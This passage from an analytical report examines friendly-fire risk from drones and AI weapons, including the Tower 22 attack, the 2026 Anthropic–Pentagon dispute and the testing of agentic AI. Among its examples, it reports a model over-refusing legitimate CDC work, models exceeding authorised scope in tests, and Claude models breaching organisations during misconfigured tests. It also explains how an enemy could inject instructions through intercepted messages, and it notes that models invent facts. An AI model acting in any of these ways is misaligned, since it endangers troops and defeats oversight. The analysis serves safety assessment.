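| 10 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1.8 km | about 9 km |
| 1 hour | 67.5 minutes | 5.9 km | about 34 km |

If the operators launch from among their own troops, friendly vehicles start about 5 kilometres from the area. That distance is enough if the map is fresh, but not if it is ten minutes old. These are worst cases, since vehicles seldom drive straight at the enemy for 17 minutes. But they may do so during a breakthrough, when commanders' information about where everyone is is also likely to be least accurate.

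Drones that guide themselves only in the last seconds need far less room, because in the 25 seconds after lock a soldier walks about 35 metres and a vehicle covers about 210. The operator has also just looked at the scene. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping an operator involved in choosing targets near friendly troops, although it doesn't help if the operator has misidentified the vehicle.

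A commander can order troops to stay behind a line until a stated time, rather than guess how far they might move. The safe distance then shrinks to little more than *e*. The drone must disarm itself at that time, which needs only a clock and no radio link. The method again depends on everyone receiving the order. An allied unit on a different network may not receive it, and a commander will not want to hold back a successful attack for a drone.

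### The opposite error at Tower 22

If troops treat anything unfamiliar as friendly, they will miss real attacks. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted two unnamed officials who thought the base might have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning at the same time. But within about a week, a Washington Post report excerpted by UAS Vision described the military's initial assessment that the base had probably not detected the drone at all, perhaps because it flew so low.

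The Army's later inquiry, as summarised by the Washington Post in Stars and Stripes (2025), did not fully support either account. At 5:30 a.m. the crew in the base's operations centre were watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later, their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the American drone, a powerful surveillance camera stayed pointed at it, and nobody assessed the object or told the base to take cover. The explosion came at 5:35.

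Crew members told investigators they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The friendly drone therefore seems to have distracted the crew rather than caused them to mistake the attacker for a friendly drone. The Army withheld more than half of the report, so this account may be incomplete. Investigators also blamed exhaustion, poor training, confusion about who could give orders, and radars that do not classify objects as drones.

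The crew could not have shot the drone down anyway, because Tower 22 had only electronic defences against drones. Four months earlier, the Army's regional command had refused the base a weapon that could shoot drones down, because the command had only one available and troops in the United States needed it for training. But four minutes would have been enough for many people to reach a bunker.

A base can sound an alarm on much weaker evidence than it needs to fire, because an alarm does not destroy a friendly drone. If one unknown object in 50 is an attack, sounding the alarm for all 50 might be worth the lost sleep, but firing at all 50 beside a landing strip would be reckless. However, soldiers who have run to a bunker 49 times for nothing may not run the next time. Better sensors would still help, as would a display that marks the expected friendly drone and highlights anything else.

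### Friend markers for small drones and infantry

Aircraft have identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and in principle an army could put a small electronic marker on every drone and soldier. For drones, the first difficulty is cost. Hindustan Times reports that a comparable device, the TFL-1 target-lock module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs $150 or more and adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone. If a marker also cost $150, fitting 100 drones that cost $1,000 each would take $15,000, the price of 15 more drones. The army would get more from buying the extra drones unless the markers saved about 15 from friendly fire. For a $50,000 reconnaissance drone that flies dozens of missions, the marker would be a cheap way to reduce the risk of losing it.

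Jamming would make the marker less useful where soldiers need it. Silence would then be poor evidence of an enemy, as it was with the Gettysburg's faulty IFF. If jamming blocked the signals of half the friendly drones in the trench example, soldiers who shot at every silent drone would destroy 45 friendly drones along with the ten hostile ones.

The enemy will also capture markers, because drones often crash in enemy territory. Ukrainian specialists were able to read the unencrypted computer from the Russian drones, and Russian specialists would certainly try the same with a Ukrainian marker. As with IFF, changing the codes frequently would limit the damage, but every unit would have to load the new ones on time, under fire. A Patriot battery with trained staff went without its Mode 1 codes in 2003, and an exhausted squad seems unlikely to do better.

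For infantry, the worst problem is that a radio signal can reveal their position. Drone pilots are already prime targets, according to Kramer, and drones without a control link are attractive partly because they do not give away their operator. A marker that transmits constantly would be dangerous to wear. One that replies only to a valid coded signal is safer, but an enemy with direction-finding equipment could still trace the reply. The drone would also have to transmit that coded signal, and the drones at Zaporizhzhia carried no communication antennas.

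Markers that do not transmit, such as patches that reflect infrared light, avoid the radio problem. A drone with a suitable camera could be programmed not to attack anyone wearing one. But mud, snow or a coat can cover a patch, and an enemy who captures one can copy it, perhaps within days. Copied patches would protect enemy soldiers from the drones, so commanders would be tempted to switch the check off.

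Electronic markers therefore look most promising for vehicles and larger, reusable drones, because transmitting adds less to the risk they already face. Markers could also help interceptor crews, who need to identify drones quickly at short range. For infantry and one-way drones, area and time limits will probably remain the main protection for some years, along with an operator who looks at the target. A marker might still be useful to soldiers if it transmitted only when they pressed a button, because transmitting adds little danger when a friendly drone is already diving at them.

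## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons

The AI-guided drones in Ukraine carry software that only finds an object in a picture and steers towards it. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic had a dispute over a different kind of software, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude. Claude learned from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the model could get American troops killed.

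### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all restrictions, and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

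Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He also thought that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops, and that they needed guardrails that did not yet exist.

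Anthropic's refusal was not a general objection to armed robots. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and thought fully autonomous ones might become critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

Amodei gave no error rate or test result. In a January email to the Pentagon, he had written that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic's engineers probably know those failures better than anyone else, but outsiders can't check their judgment without figures. The company also had a reason besides reliability, telling the court that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

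It is also unclear exactly which weapons the limit covered. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that fire by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. NDTV reported that Anthropic wanted people to make the final decision to use force, which would also rule out these supervised weapons.

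### The Pentagon's position

Hegseth met Amodei two days before the statement. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that military authority and operational control belong to the president and Hegseth's department, "not a tech company".

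This position does not require Claude to be reliable enough to run a weapon, and the Pentagon did not publicly claim that it was. An official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

A supplier's limits can also make a system less safe. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. A crew with a missile one minute away has no time to call. A model trained to refuse some tasks may also refuse legitimate ones, as a commercial version of Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix that, but a refusal during an air attack could kill people before anyone could fix it. However, the court found that the two disputed limits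 on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

### Two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the designation in March under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

The California court set aside one designation on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, and that a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries did not cover the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

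On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks can count as manipulating it under the second law, even without bad intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

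Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. No decision could be found as of early December 2026.

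Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon. At the appeal hearing in May, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge called the model "unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box". The judges meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is also a reason not to let any such model fire a weapon. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier to national security than other models of its kind.

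### Reliability and authority

The dispute is about whether today's general-purpose models are reliable enough to control weapons, who decides how the military uses them, and whether a supplier may set limits. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A government can have the right to field a weapon that then kills its own soldiers, and a company can be entitled to refuse a sale even if its reason is mistaken.

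Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about authority than their public argument suggested. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier. The California court accepted that the department may choose its suppliers freely. The courts still disagree about how far the government can go in punishing a supplier over its terms.

How a government treats its suppliers could affect the reliability of their weapons, which is what matters most to the infantry beside them. South Africa's defence minister said the manufacturer of the gun that failed at Lohatla never told the army that a similar gun had failed elsewhere. If AI companies conclude that they could lose their government business by raising doubts about a product, some may not disclose those doubts.

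### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes a person initiating each action in current practice. In later systems, AI would initiate actions while people monitored them, and completely autonomous systems might follow. If those actions include firing, the monitored systems would work as Patriot's automatic mode did in 2003.

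The doctrine also warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use.

These warnings are sensible but hard to apply. A commander who approves 200 correct recommendations in a row may be relying on the AI too much or may have good software. Testers can tell the difference only when a recommendation is wrong, so they would have to insert wrong ones, as they could insert false tracks to test air defence crews.

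The case for more AI is that it could catch human mistakes. Under the doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms to check whether a report is true, and some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. In this role, the system cannot fire at anyone, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time.

### What a general-purpose model adds to the assurance problem

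In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. An agent is a model combined with software that gives it memory, tools and a way to work through a task in steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods can support confidence in such systems.

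They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. They concluded that all eight assumptions are weaker for agents. They inferred this from how agents and test methods work, without testing an agent. Classified programmes may also have better methods. But the argument is strong, and several of the problems would be worse in a weapon.

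Testers need to bound a system's behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the rest. They can list the terrains, weather and vehicles that a target recogniser will meet, but they cannot list the inputs of a general-purpose model, which has no fixed task, accepts any text and chooses its own sources. Richard and colleagues describe one such scenario, in which an agent maintains a shared picture for a group of warships and decides which sensors to query. On the Gettysburg, such an agent might have queried the carrier for the number of jets still in the air, or it might have kept querying the faulty IFF. A test in which it did one would be weak evidence that it would not do the other.

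A small change in wording can also change a language model's answer, because the model selects each piece of the answer according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Because the selection is probabilistic, even the same wording can produce different answers on different runs. If a report contains ten facts and a soldier could phrase each in three ways, the same situation could be described in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways.

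The variation grows when an agent works in steps, because each output becomes part of the next input. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten steps has no errors 90 percent of the time, and a chain of 50 steps only 61 percent. Real errors are not independent, because an agent may notice an earlier mistake or build on it. Testers therefore have to run whole chains as well as single steps.

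A model may also invent facts, because it produces likely text. It might write "no friendly forces within two kilometres" even if no sensor or unit has reported this. Designers can require every such statement to cite a stored report and have an ordinary program check that the report exists. This catches statements with no report behind them, but not misreadings of real reports. Invented facts are harder to spot when agents exchange summaries in ordinary language. If three agents repeat one invented position, a fourth may count them as three independent sources. This common-cause failure would defeat the cross-checking intended in the targeting doctrine.

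Frequent new versions of a model make old tests less useful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of earlier models and people. This is good practice, but a thorough safety test for a weapon could take so long that a newer model replaces the one being tested before the test ends.

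The court also accepted that a deployed model does not change by itself. Richard and colleagues warn, however, that an agent may differ from one week to the next without any declared update. Both can be true, because the agent's stored memory grows while the model stays the same. A note from Monday that "vehicles on the northern road are hostile" could influence the agent's recommendations on Thursday, after an allied unit has taken the road.

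An enemy can hide instructions in the text a language model reads. The model receives its orders and its information in the same stream of text, and it may mistake one for the other. An enemy who knows that an agent reads intercepted radio messages could transmit one telling it to treat certain vehicles as hostile. This might take only a sentence, whereas the older kind of deception required a vehicle that looked friendly or hostile to a sensor. Developers can train a model to ignore such messages, which makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out.

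### When a model exceeds its limits

Limits on area, time and target are the main protection against drones that choose their own targets, so a model that might not stay within them is especially dangerous. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

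In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Richard and colleagues take that month's disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that even the developers of such models have not solved the problem of evaluating them. None of these cases involved a weapon, and they do not give a failure rate for one. But they are a good reason to enforce limits with separate software, as run-time assurance does, rather than with a written instruction such as "attack only inside this area".

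Richard and colleagues think testers cannot support a broad claim that an agent is safe, but could support narrow claims about it if the methods mature. The examples below apply their four kinds of claim to a hypothetical agent that proposes targets.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited mission | The agent handles only missile launchers inside one area where there are no friendly troops |
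| Correct steps as well as a correct answer | It checked current friendly positions before proposing each target |
| Limits that software enforces | A separate program rejects any target outside the area |
| Known variation between runs | Given the same reports 1,000 times, it proposed a different target in at most five runs |

Each claim would need an expiry date and a named person responsible for renewing it. Richard and colleagues also raised the question of whether an operator can effectively supervise an agent at all, but left it for later research. The April doctrine's plan for AI that acts under human monitoring depends on the answer.

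No public evidence shows that a general-purpose model is reliable enough to select and attack targets near friendly troops. Amodei was probably right about the models of early 2026, but the main support for his view is this lack of evidence, since he published no measurements.

### Better than people, or below a fixed limit

Even good measurements would not settle the question without a standard to compare them with. One possible standard is that a weapon need only make mistakes less often than people doing the same task, since someone will do the task anyway. Suppose that crews attack one in 1,000 of the friendly vehicles they meet, and an autonomous weapon attacks one in 2,000. If the army waits until the weapon's rate falls to one in 100,000, its crews will meanwhile attack twice as many friendly vehicles as the weapon would have. Friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties in the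 1991 Gulf War, so a machine might well do better than people.

But the army has to compare the autonomous weapon with the best available alternative. A crew that receives the same software's advice and makes the final decision might attack only one friendly vehicle in 4,000. The autonomous weapon would then be better than an unaided crew but worse than a crew advised by the software, which the army could use instead.

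The other standard is an absolute limit on harm that applies however badly people perform. The strongest reason for it is that copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 weapons each meet one friendly vehicle a day. If crews control the weapons, each meeting has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in an attack. If software controls them, there are no attacks except on one day in 2,000, when some new condition makes every copy attack.

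| Who controls the 100 weapons | Average rate of friendly vehicles attacked | A very bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | one every 10 days | two or three |
| Software, and nobody stops it | one every 20 days | 100 |
| Software, stopped after ten attacks | one every 200 days | 10 |

The software passes the comparison with people even if nobody stops it, because on average it attacks half as many friendly vehicles as crews do. Yet it could destroy most of an allied battalion's vehicles in one day. The software would have a 98.5 percent chance of completing a 30-day trial without a mistake, while crews would attack about three friendly vehicles in that time.

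People's errors can also be correlated. The Gettysburg's crew targeted three friendly jets within minutes because they shared a mistaken belief. But that belief was confined to one ship, whereas a faulty model could cause the same error in every weapon that uses it.

A weapon that shares its model with many others should therefore have to beat the best human arrangement on average and also meet a fixed limit on how many friendly vehicles one fault can destroy before someone stops it. Engineers can work towards the second requirement without making the model more accurate. They could install a new version on ten weapons at a time, cap the number of attacks per hour, or make every weapon pause when one of them reports a suspected mistake. Each measure also gives an enemy a way to weaken the defence, for example by faking reports of mistakes.

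For a single weapon under close supervision, the comparison with people may be enough. For a larger force, how much the fixed limit matters depends on whether copies of a model repeat one another's errors more than crews do. Testers could check this by giving 100 scenarios to 20 crews and to 20 copies of the agent, with the reports worded differently each time. If each group made 20 errors in its 2,000 trials, the averages would be equal. But if the crews' errors fell in 20 different scenarios and all of the agent's fell in one, the agent would be far more dangerous to deploy in large numbers. If the agent's errors were as scattered as the crews', the comparison of averages would be much more informative.

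Testers would also need more data to compare average error rates. They would need about 47,000 encounters with friendly vehicles for the crews, and as many for the weapon, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 at the usual 5 percent significance level. Armies could collect much of the data on crews in training exercises if they recorded every friendly vehicle that a crew saw and left alone. They would also need to measure how long commanders take to notice a wrong attack and stop the other weapons, with the radio links jammed in some trials.
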